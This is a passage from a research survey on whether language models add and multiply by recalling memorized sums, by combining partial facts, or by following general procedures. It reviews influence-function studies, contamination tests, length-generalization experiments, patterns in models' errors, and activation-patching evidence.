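Finding a sum in a document doesn't tell us whether the document affected the model. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to measure that effect. Ideally, one would retrain the model without the document and compare, as in Feldman's definition of memorization. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

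influence of document *x* = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*x*, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of its answer, and L for its prediction error on the document. Training on the document moves the parameters against ∇L, the direction in which the error rises fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how the error on the whole training set curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the movement in directions that would sharply raise the error on the rest of the data. ∇f converts the movement into a change in the log-probability of the answer. A score of 1 means the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

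The full Hessian is too large to compute, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation that Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, had applied to models with up to 52 billion parameters. To check that the scores reflect real effects, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions, some of which require addition or subtraction, then repeated the fine-tuning without 2,000 of them. Accuracy was 38% when they removed the most influential questions and 57% when they removed random ones.

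In the main experiment, the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on the answers of two of Cohere's Command R models. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the model with 7 billion parameters, 20 of the mathematical questions were two-step calculations such as (7−4)×7, with an instruction to think step by step. The researchers then searched each question's 500 most influential documents for the answer. For the smaller model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the model with 35 billion parameters, the figures were 30% and zero.

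The sample contained many of the calculations. For 13 of the 20 two-step problems, the researchers searched part of the sample separately and found the answer to at least one step in documents outside the top 500. A document's influence on one problem also tended to predict its influence on others of the same type with different numbers. For (5−3)×12, the second most influential document was a worksheet on the order of operations that includes 5−3. The same worksheet was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 problems, so that one subtraction can hardly explain its influence. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from such documents and apply them, which is different from retrieving facts.

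This is good evidence about how the models lay out a solution, but weaker evidence about how they get from 7−4 to 3. The scores cover the whole written response, including phrases like "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". A document can rank high because it teaches that layout, while a document containing 7−4=3 can directly help with only a few tokens. The researchers attribute some of the similarity between problems to formatting.

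Another difficulty is that the training text must contain 7−4=3 so often that one copy makes almost no difference, even if the model retrieves the answer from a table. Repetition may not be the whole explanation, because the height of Mount Everest is also very common online, yet the documents ranked 1st, 4th, 6th and 7th for that question all gave the answer.

The documents that contain a needed step also matter to some degree. The researchers found 43 of them for the smaller model, and 9 were in the top 0.02% of the ranking, compared with 35 of the 73 documents that answered factual questions. Nine is far more than chance would produce, but part of the excess must arise because pages of arithmetic rank high in general and because the researchers searched the top of the ranking more thoroughly. The result is still consistent with some retrieval of single steps.

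Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents outside the sample, though they think this unlikely for such simple calculations. Their method also leaves out fine-tuning data and the attention layers. Sampling is avoidable in principle. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a method that scored all 365 million passages in an 8-billion-parameter model's training text, but the researchers applied it to factual statements.

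*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) reports a similar contrast by another method. It compares the probabilities that models give to their outputs with the frequency of related phrases in the pretraining text. The correlation was strongest for factual questions, and it grew with model size only for those questions.

Grosse and colleagues also found that a document's influence falls to almost nothing if its key phrases appear in the opposite order from the test text. If the same is true of sums, training on 59+36=95 does little to help a model store 36+59=95, so overlooking reversed sums in a search of the training data matters less than it seems to.

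### New problems and altered word problems

Researchers who can't search a model's training data can test the model on problems created after it was trained. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* to explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers, had improved Qwen2.5 models' results on mathematics tests even when the rewards were random. They suspected *contamination*, the presence of test questions in the training data.

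Researchers cut off each question in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 problems, after 60% of its text and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer questions, the Qwen model completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly. The Qwen model had evidently memorized much of MATH-500.

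For a clean test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random calculations of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. One of the five-step problems is:

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

Training on such problems with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. This supports the explanation that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers to MATH-500. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers gave partial credit for close answers on the new problems.

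The whole expression is almost certainly new, but its parts, such as 45² = 2025 and 35³ = 42,875, appear in tables of squares and cubes. A model could recall these values and combine them in writing. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, and they take this as evidence that the model had not memorized the problems. That is reasonable for whole expressions, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show how the model does each step. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will solve about 90% of five-step problems and 82% of ten-step problems, whether it retrieves the steps or computes them.

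Altered word problems have the same limitation. GSM-Symbolic takes problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and fills in new numbers. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) used it to rule out word-for-word overlap with the training text. The paper reports that small models tend to copy their final answer from a number in their written working, on both new and old problems. So a model may not need to calculate anything when it writes a correct final answer.

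In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) kept GSM8K's original numbers but added irrelevant sentences, such as "He runs 60 meters each sprint" in a problem about the profit from renovating a house. Adding one such sentence with a number in it cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct from 94.1% to 84.5%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, fell only from 97.4% to 95.7%. When the researchers deleted the question at the end of each problem, models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time.

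Sun and colleagues suggest that the models rely on memory or pattern matching. A model might have memorized the missing question, but it could also infer from a story about buying and repairing a house that the question will be about profit. A model that uses the 60 meters in its answer has chosen the wrong calculation but may still carry it out correctly. These tests show how well models understand a problem and whether they recognize a published one, but they provide very little evidence about how a model adds two numbers once it has set up the sum.

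Rewording a published question doesn't always remove the advantage of having seen it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded test questions in OLMo 3's training data, despite its developers' efforts to filter them out. In controlled experiments, training on these reworded duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, by up to 22 percentage points but did not help on a comparison test. Fine-tuning on a realistic number of duplicates also improved accuracy on questions from the same test that had no duplicates in the training set. In arithmetic, a model could learn something useful about 36+59 from 36+58 or 46+59, and searching the training data for the exact sum would not detect this.

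### What a clean search can exclude

Suppose a complete search of a model's training text finds no form of 4821+3957, yet the model answers 8778. The model can't have retrieved that whole sum. If it does equally well on a thousand such sums, whole-sum retrieval can't explain how it adds four-digit numbers. No real search is this complete, but an incomplete search can still be strong evidence against retrieval if it finds only a tiny share of the problems the model gets right. The GPT-3 search therefore makes whole-sum retrieval very unlikely for most three-digit problems, even though it missed many forms.

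The same search can't rule out that the model combines partial facts, since the model could have learned from other sums that 1 plus 7 ends in 8. If final digits are evenly spread, one in every hundred additions in the training text has a first number ending in 1 and a second ending in 7. Researchers would have to show that the text contains none of these additions, which is impractical for any large collection of web pages. Failing to find the tested sum also gives no reason to prefer a general procedure to partial facts as the explanation, since both predict correct answers here.

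If the search finds the sum, it doesn't rule out any of the three accounts, because a model could compute 36+59 even if the answer was in its training data. Most two-digit sums probably do appear there, so to distinguish the accounts, researchers have to train a model on text from which they have removed the sum.

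## Failures on longer numbers and the pattern of wrong answers

Another way to rule out recall is to ask for sums of very long numbers. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ pairs of 35-digit numbers, so a random pair is almost certain to be new. In the controlled version of this test, researchers train a model on numbers of up to, say, 20 digits and then give it longer ones. Most models in these experiments fail within a few extra digits. We might expect a model that has learned the school method to keep giving correct answers, since that method works at any length.

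### Training on short sums and testing on longer ones

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* fine-tuned several small open models on 50,000 random additions each, and then tested them on 2,000 sums of the same lengths, 2,000 one or two digits longer, and 2,000 three or four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest operands in training | Accuracy at training lengths (%) | 1–2 digits longer (%) | 3–4 digits longer (%) |
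|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with marked digit positions | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

The models answered most of the 15-digit and 30-digit test sums correctly, even though nearly all of those sums were absent from their training data. A lack of stored whole sums therefore doesn't explain why accuracy collapses beyond the training lengths.

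The positions of the digits change as numbers get longer. A transformer needs some signal of each token's position, and many models add a separate vector for each position in the text. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) points out that such a model has to learn the rules of addition separately for every position. The study trained models on numbers of up to five digits. The largest models still got 75% of 17-digit sums right when they used an encoding that marks the distance between tokens instead.

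McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, went much further by giving each digit an extra vector, called an Abacus embedding, for its place within its number. They wrote all numbers backwards, units first, so the units digits of both operands and of the answer share one vector, the tens digits share the next, and so on. During training, they started counting places at a random number from 1 to 100. The digits of 123 might get places 1, 2 and 3 in one batch and 58, 59 and 60 in another, so the model could learn the vectors for high places from short numbers.

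Training 16-layer models from scratch on 20 million sums with operands of up to 20 digits took one day on a single graphics card. On longer operands of up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with the new vectors got 92.9% of sums right. Feeding the input back in at every layer and running some layers more than once raised this to 99.1%.

*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) used a similar idea, giving the same position number to all digits with the same place value. After training on operands of up to 30 digits, the median one-layer model got more than 95% of sums right at lengths up to 200 digits. Training on up to 10 digits was enough to reach 70 digits.

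Models can also learn to add longer numbers without special position vectors. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a six-layer transformer with no position encoding on 2 million backwards sums of up to 16 digits. They then had it answer 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for each further length. The model reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits, though its own answers were the only ones it was trained on for numbers longer than 16 digits. The short sums must therefore have contained all the information about addition that it needed, and the later rounds gave it practice with longer inputs.

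### Whether a failure means that there is no rule

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* draws on an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an invented operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No finite list of examples can determine which rule the person is following. The researchers argue that a model with the real rule would extend it to longer numbers, or at worst lose accuracy gradually. They take a sudden collapse in accuracy to mean that the model learned regularities tied to its training range.

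Their own results weaken this inference. They added position vectors like those of McLeish and colleagues to one version of Qwen3-0.6B. These vectors mark the columns but contain no information about carrying, yet accuracy on sums one or two digits longer than those in training rose from 0 to 73%. Much of the original failure must have come from trouble finding the right digits, which a model can have even if it can add them correctly. The researchers acknowledge that a length test measures both finding the digits and adding them. According to the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, such changes often can't be made to a large model after training, so large models may have this weakness for reasons unrelated to how they add.

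The fixed number of layers may also cause failures on longer numbers. If a model writes the units first, each forward pass only has to add one column and a carry, however long the numbers are. Cho and colleagues proved that a one-layer model that writes in this order can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of the model's vectors.

Models usually write the answer from left to right, so they have to work out the carries before writing the first digit. For example, 444444+555555 is 999999, but 444445+555555 is 1000000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the operands. A method that passes the carry along one column per layer would run out of layers on long numbers.

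Some evidence suggests that the number of steps matters. *Position as Probability* (2025) compares earlier methods, including a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. The looped transformer added perfectly when it ran for the preset number of rounds, but its accuracy fell to zero with more or fewer rounds, even though its weights, and so whatever rule it had learned, were the same.

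*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that added two numbers almost perfectly but got no multi-digit multiplications right. The model wrote out the partial products correctly and then had to add as many as nine of them at once. For 983×43 it gave 43,992 instead of 42,269. The paper attributes this failure to the small number of layers. That is plausible, but comparing the model with a deeper one trained on the same data would be a better test.

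Success on long numbers is easier to interpret than failure. No model has room for a table of 100-digit sums, so the models of McLeish and colleagues cannot be retrieving whole sums. Even if they look up one-digit sums, combining them in the same way in every column is a general procedure. However, these models are small and were trained only on arithmetic, so their success shows that a transformer can learn such a procedure but not whether general-purpose language models do.

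### How well large models handle long numbers

In *AI-rithmetic*, Google researchers asked several leading 2025 models to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 random problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Some of these models, such as GPT-5, are reasoning models that can write hidden working before they answer, so the test may not measure direct answers alone.

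GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. A length that is a multiple of three doesn't make the sum itself easier, so some of the errors must come from how the model reads and writes numbers.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* reports that Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning switched off, got 26% of sums right at 35 digits and 13% at 50. This decline is much more gradual than the collapse of the small fine-tuned models. If the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others, 26% at 35 digits implies about 96.2% accuracy per digit. That predicts 15% at 50 digits, close to the actual result. Two lengths with 100 problems each can't establish this, but the figures look more like small errors adding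 up than a sudden limit. A general procedure that occasionally gets a column wrong would produce the same decline.

Tests of direct multiplication use much shorter numbers. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave Qwen3.5-397B ten worked examples and then asked it to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. It got 90.6% of the products right. As with four-digit sums, training text is very unlikely to repeat enough of these products for a model to store them, so the model probably did not retrieve whole products from memory.

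### What the wrong answers should look like

Each account suggests a different kind of mistake. Take 48×39, which is 1872:

- If the model retrieves whole products, it might find the wrong entry and give the answer to a neighbouring problem, such as 1833 (47×39) or 1824 (48×38).
- If it combines partial facts, some of them may be right and others missing. An answer like 1892 has about the right size and the right last digit but the wrong tens digit.
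- If it follows a procedure and makes a slip with a carry, one column will be off by one, as in 1772.

A single mistake, like one of GPT-3's missed carries, can fit more than one account, so patterns across thousands of mistakes are more informative.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from one-digit problems up to three digits by four. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right. Its wrong answers missed by only 1.1% on average, which for 48×39 = 1872 would be an error of about 20. It got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, but in 92.7% of these cases the wrong and right digits were both odd or both even. Chance would give about 44%. So for 1872 the model would tend to make mistakes like 1892 or 1852, and rarely ones like 1862. But in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one, which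 turns an odd digit even or an even digit odd.

If the model retrieved whole products, there would be no reason to expect this. The neighbouring products 1833 and 1824 are both close to 1872, but the tens digit is odd in 1833 and even in 1824. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

The remainders of two operands after division by 20 determine the last digit of their product and whether its tens digit is odd or even. Here the remainders are 8 and 19, and 8×19 is 152, which leaves a remainder of 12 after division by 20, so the product must end in 12, 32, 52, 72 or 92. There are only 400 pairs of such remainders, but the exact tens digit depends on the last two digits of each operand, which form 10,000 pairs. A model that had learned the smaller set of facts and could roughly estimate the product's size would make just these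 mistakes.

This pattern fits well with the idea that models combine partial facts, but it may occur in only a few models. The parity figure was 69.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which was more accurate overall, and 67.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It was no better than chance for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, but these models got fewer than 30% of the problems right, so many of their answers may have been little more than guesses.

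### Mappings from a few digits to one digit

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024; journal version 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues give the most developed argument that models multiply by combining partial facts. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,480 to 64,800 multiplications of three- to five-digit numbers, then checked each digit of the answers separately. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, even with the smallest training set. Accuracy on the middle digits of the longer answers fell to about 10%, the same as guessing.

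To explain this U-shaped curve, Deng and colleagues define a *subgroup* as a mapping from some of the input digits to one output digit. They measure its quality by replacing all other input digits with zeros, doing the multiplication, and checking whether the chosen output digit is still right:

quality of a subgroup = share of problems in which the chosen digit survives the replacement

For 48×39 = 1872, we can try three subgroups that each use two input digits:

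| Output digit | Input digits kept | Multiplication with zeros | Digit predicted | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 8 and 9 | 8 × 9 = 72 | 2 | 2 |
| First | 4 and 3 | 40 × 30 = 1200 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 and 3 | 8 × 30 = 240 | 4 | 7 |

The subgroup for the last digit works for every pair of numbers, so its quality is 1. The subgroup for the first digit often works, but it fails for 27×38, where 20×30 is 600 and the answer is 1026. In 48×39, the tens digit depends on 8×3, 4×9 and the carry from 8×9, so no two input digits are enough to determine it.

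Deng and colleagues calculated the best quality available from a small number of input digits and found the same U-shape as in the models' accuracy. They conclude that models first learn the mappings that need the fewest digits and add more complicated ones only as training continues.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned the models on false rules. One rule multiplied every product by 4, so that 13×10 became 520. This changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points compared with true multiplication. Keeping only the last digit of each product raised accuracy by 10.7 points for Llama and 18.9 for Gemma. Difficulty seems to depend on how varied the answers are, and hardly at all on whether the models had seen the rule before. But multiplying by 4 is an easy extra step for a model that can already multiply, so the experiment doesn't show that the models treat the digits as meaningless symbols.

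These results are strong evidence against whole-product retrieval. The models nearly always got the last digit right after training on at most 64,800 examples, though there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. Retrieving a stored product would give the middle digits as well as the last one.

The evidence against a general procedure is much weaker. In long multiplication, the units column of a five-digit problem contains one product of two digits, while the middle column contains five, plus a carry, so someone who follows the school method and makes occasional slips will also make most of their mistakes in the middle. The measure also can't distinguish whether a model gets from the input digits to the output by a table, a set of facts or a rule when a subgroup includes every input digit, because the quality of that subgroup is always 1.

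The training sets were also small. McLeish and colleagues trained looped transformers on many more examples, and the models reached near-perfect accuracy on products of numbers with up to 15 digits, the longest they were trained on. So the difficulty with middle digits may be a temporary stage of learning, as Deng and colleagues expect.

### Addition errors near a carry

Addition has fewer intermediate values than multiplication, so its errors are easier to trace. *The Shape of Addition* tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. Most of the wrong digits were off by one, and they clustered in particular columns.

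The researchers explain this with a quantity they call the carry potential. In 123+392+136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is 1.4+0.11, or 1.51, and the correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. They propose that the model forms a slightly noisy estimate of the potential and rounds it down. A standard deviation of about 0.05 for the noise fits the errors best. With a potential of 1.51, the estimate will almost never cross a whole number. With 1.95, it will exceed 2 about 16% of the time, and the model will then carry 2 instead of 1. The observed error rate matched this prediction quite closely, with peaks near whole numbers and very few errors halfway between them.

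The researchers found a matching arrangement in the model's last layer. Activations form ten clusters, one for each digit the model might write, and each cluster divides according to the carry. If the digits in a column add up to 1, the activation is in the cluster for 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the carry is 0, 1 or 2. These three groups lie along a path, and the activations behind wrong answers are mostly between them. When they pushed activations along such a path, the model switched to the next digit, and activations close to a boundary needed the smallest push.

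The carry seems to be the weak point. The researchers used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the activations and to correct the output when it did not match them. This brought digit accuracy to 86.7%. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they replaced the carry probe's reading with the true carry, but only to 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum instead.

Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* counts a "close carry" error when a model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These account for most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors. With the school method, a column that adds up to 10 is no harder than one that adds up to 14, since both mean carrying 1. The concentration of errors around 9 and 10 makes sense if the model estimates how close the column is to the threshold for carrying. It could also arise if the model uses too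 few columns to the right, because a column whose digits add up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one.

In most of their errors, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead shift one operand by a few places and then add correctly. For 555555+123456, an answer starting with 567900 would count as this kind of error, because 5555550+123456 is 5679006. The researchers required at least the first six digits to match, which would happen by chance in only about 0.002% of cases. A model that retrieved whole sums from memory could not produce such an answer, since nobody would have written it after that sum.

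The carry errors are harder to assign to one account. An estimate of size that the model rounds to a whole number resembles the partial fact that 36+59 is near 92. But if the model makes the same estimate in every column and for every pair of numbers, it is also following a general procedure with a noisy step. The rounding explanation also doesn't extend to every operation. When Bolton and colleagues fitted the same curve to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit multiplications, it fit worse than a flat line.

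## Changing operands and partial results inside a model

Wrong answers give only indirect evidence of how a model gets from the operands to the answer. A more direct test is to change the model's activations partway through a forward pass and see what it answers. Unless the model retrieves whole sums, it should have some intermediate quantity, such as a last digit or a carry, that changes the answer predictably when replaced.

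### How the operands reach the last token

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used activation patching to trace where four models handle arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the operands, such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" and the same question with other numbers. They patched the output of one MLP or attention layer, at one token at a time, from the first question into the second and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers moved:

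indirect effect = ½ × [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

Here r is the answer to the question that supplied the activation, and r′ is the answer to the question that received it. P is the probability the model assigns to an answer before the swap, and P\* is the probability after it. The effect is large if the swap makes r much more probable and r′ much less probable.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, swaps had large effects in three places: the first MLP layer at the operands, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. To find out what information each place carries, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs that have the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. If a layer carries information about the operands, swapping its output should still have an effect. If it carries the result, the swap should have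 little effect, because the result is the same in both prompts.

The effect of the late MLPs at the last token almost disappeared, while attention in the same layers as before had the largest effects. The researchers concluded that attention carries the operands to the last token and the MLPs there turn them into a result. The table gives the late MLPs' share of the total effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic scale.

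| Pairs of questions | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | Goat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share when the answers differ (%) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 36.1 | 33.5 |
| Share when the answers are the same (%) | 4.4 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

GPT-J was also tested on two tasks that need no arithmetic. In one, it had to find a number in the question, as in "Paul has 3 apples and 5 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The late MLPs' share of the effect was only 8.7%. In the other, it had to recall facts about a named subject, such as which country Paris is the capital of, and the share was 4.2%. Most of the effect for facts came from early MLPs at the subject's name.

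Stolfo and colleagues also compared the tasks at the level of individual components of the layer-19 MLP's output. They ranked the 4,096 components by their effect on each task and compared the top 400. Half of the top components for sums in digits were also in the top 400 for sums in words. The overlap was 22% to 23% with the number-finding task and 9% to 10% with the fact-recall task, the latter as expected by chance.

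These models handle sums differently from facts, but they could still be retrieving the sums. A model can look up a fact about Paris as soon as it reads the name. A sum depends on two numbers at different positions, so a model could look it up in a table only after attention had brought both numbers to the same position. Even pure lookup would therefore have to happen later for sums than for facts, so we would expect this difference on all three accounts.

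Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, made narrower swaps in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open 44-layer model from EleutherAI. The prompts in each pair differed only in one operand or in the operator. During a run on "78+62=", for example, they replaced the output of one attention layer at the last token with its output from "78+93=" or "78−62=". At layer 14, swapping in the output from the subtraction prompt cut the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. They conclude that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings the operands and the operator to the last token.

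Baeumel and colleagues also applied the model's output step to the activations at the last token after each layer. The first operand was the top prediction after at least one attention layer in 49% of additions, and the second in 45%, but usually only one of them appeared for a given sum. They suggest that the model treats one operand as the argument of a function that gradually transforms the other into the result. The absence of an operand from the top predictions is weak evidence for this. As they acknowledge, the model needs both operands to answer correctly, so the missing one must be present in a form that the output step doesn't reveal.

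### Why swapping an operand is not enough

Suppose we replace the model's activation for 36 with its activation for 26 during a run on "36+59=", and the answer changes from 95 to 85. The model could give 85 by looking up 26 and 59 in a table, by combining partial facts about a number near 26 and one near 60, or by applying a general procedure to 26 and 59. The change doesn't distinguish these methods, because all of them depend on both operands. Replacing the result doesn't distinguish them either, since every model that answers must represent its answer somewhere before writing it.

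Changing an intermediate quantity, unlike changing an operand, can help distinguish computation from retrieval. If we could leave 36 and 59 alone but change the carry from 1 to 0, a model that uses the carry should answer 85, while a model that looks up 36+59 has no carry to change. We could also replace one fact about the last digit with another, as Lindsey and colleagues did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

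Such a test is convincing only if the model gives the specific new answer that the change implies. A swap that only makes the answer wrong shows that the activation mattered, but not what it represented. The test must also distinguish the quantity from the answer itself, which is surprisingly hard.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate quantities inside models, ran into this problem when it looked for the carry in a Llama model. Swaps at the last token in the middle layers seemed to move the carry from one sum to another, but in the pairs of sums tested, the carry always changed with the tens digit of the answer. For example, the operands in 36+59=95 and 31+54=85 have the same tens digits, so the carry alone decides whether the answer starts with 9 or 8. Moving an already computed 8 from the second sum to the first therefore has the same effect as moving a carry of 0. The paper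 concludes that the swaps probably moved the tens digit.

Successfully swapping a real intermediate quantity would be strong evidence against whole-sum retrieval. It would be weaker evidence for a general procedure, since a model that combines partial facts also has intermediate quantities. The swap would favor a general procedure only if it worked for every pair of operands and the same rule always led from the new value to the new answer.

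### Numbers as a line and four circles

The Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gives a detailed account of what might lie between the operands and the answer. In their account, the activation for a number a has the form

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

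The first of the nine values in brackets is the number's position on the line, and each following pair is its position on one of the algorithm's four dials. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, which explains the name. C is a grid of weights that turns the nine values into an activation with thousands of entries. The researchers estimated C by regression, using the model's activations for the numbers 0 to 99.

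For GPT-J, they propose that addition takes four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices, each at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a+b.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few more attention heads turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The third step has to add angles, although the model has only their cosines and sines. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses the standard identities:

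cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x+y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On the dial with 10 marks, 36 is at 216 degrees, with a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59. The number 59 is at 324 degrees, with a cosine of 0.81 and a sine of −0.59. The first identity gives a cosine of −0.65 − 0.35 = −1 for the sum, and the second gives a sine of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The sum is therefore at 180 degrees, the mark for 5.

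Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the line alone is enough for addition by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers and adding positions along it. The line explained 99.7% of the variation, but for sums up to 100, adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. The dials seem to protect against small errors, much as writing numbers in digits does for people.

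#### Evidence from patching

To test the first step, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first operand and patched in the activation for the right one. Sometimes they instead patched in a reconstruction of that activation with only nine adjustable values per number. The table shows how much the right answer's score rose at the layer where the patch worked best.

| What they inserted for the first operand | Rise in the right answer's score |
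|---|---|
| The original activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix also beat the directions of greatest variation when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the other 20%. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the reconstruction had no such effect. GPT-J evidently uses something close to a helix to represent the operands of an addition. The helix fits less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5, where the nine directions of greatest variation did better.

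All these experiments replace an operand, so they show how the model stores 36 but not how it uses that number. The case for the Clock algorithm depends on the last token, where activations fit the helix for a+b so well that at some layers the helix's nine values had more effect than a 27-dimensional summary of the activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this "compelling evidence" that all three models use the algorithm.

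But a+b is the answer, and a model that represents all numbers as helices may well represent 95 as a helix however it arrived at 95, including by looking it up. The helix for a+b shows how the model stores its answer just before it produces output, which fits the fourth step well but is not evidence about the third.

GPT-J could still complete 80% of the prompts when the researchers kept only 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, and replaced the rest with their averages. The inputs to these 4,587 neurons rise and fall in waves as a, b or a+b increases, with the same four periods as the dials. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. In MLPs 14 to 18, the waves mostly follow a and b separately, and from MLP 19 onward they mostly follow a+b.

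A neuron that responds this way to every tenth number is active for many sums, while an entry in a table of whole sums would be active for only one, so whole-sum retrieval is unlikely in GPT-J. The neuron's response doesn't distinguish the Clock algorithm from combined partial facts, because a response to every tenth value of a+b is also a response to its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know exactly how the model gets from the helices for a and b to the helix for a+b, and that they could not isolate the identities in its activations. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic sometimes use another method, called "Pizza".

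GPT-J's mistakes fit the account of the output stage fairly well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, as would be expected if the model were missing carries. The researchers instead point out that the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so if the right answer is 95, the scores for 85 and 105 are also high.

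The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix for a+b had less effect in this model, which Kantamneni and Tegmark think probably uses modified or additional methods.

### Learning which part of an activation to swap

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with a guess about how models represent numbers. Distributed alignment search, a method developed by Geiger and others, starts from a quantity that the model might use, such as a carry, and looks for the part of the activation that contains it, without first guessing how the model represents it.

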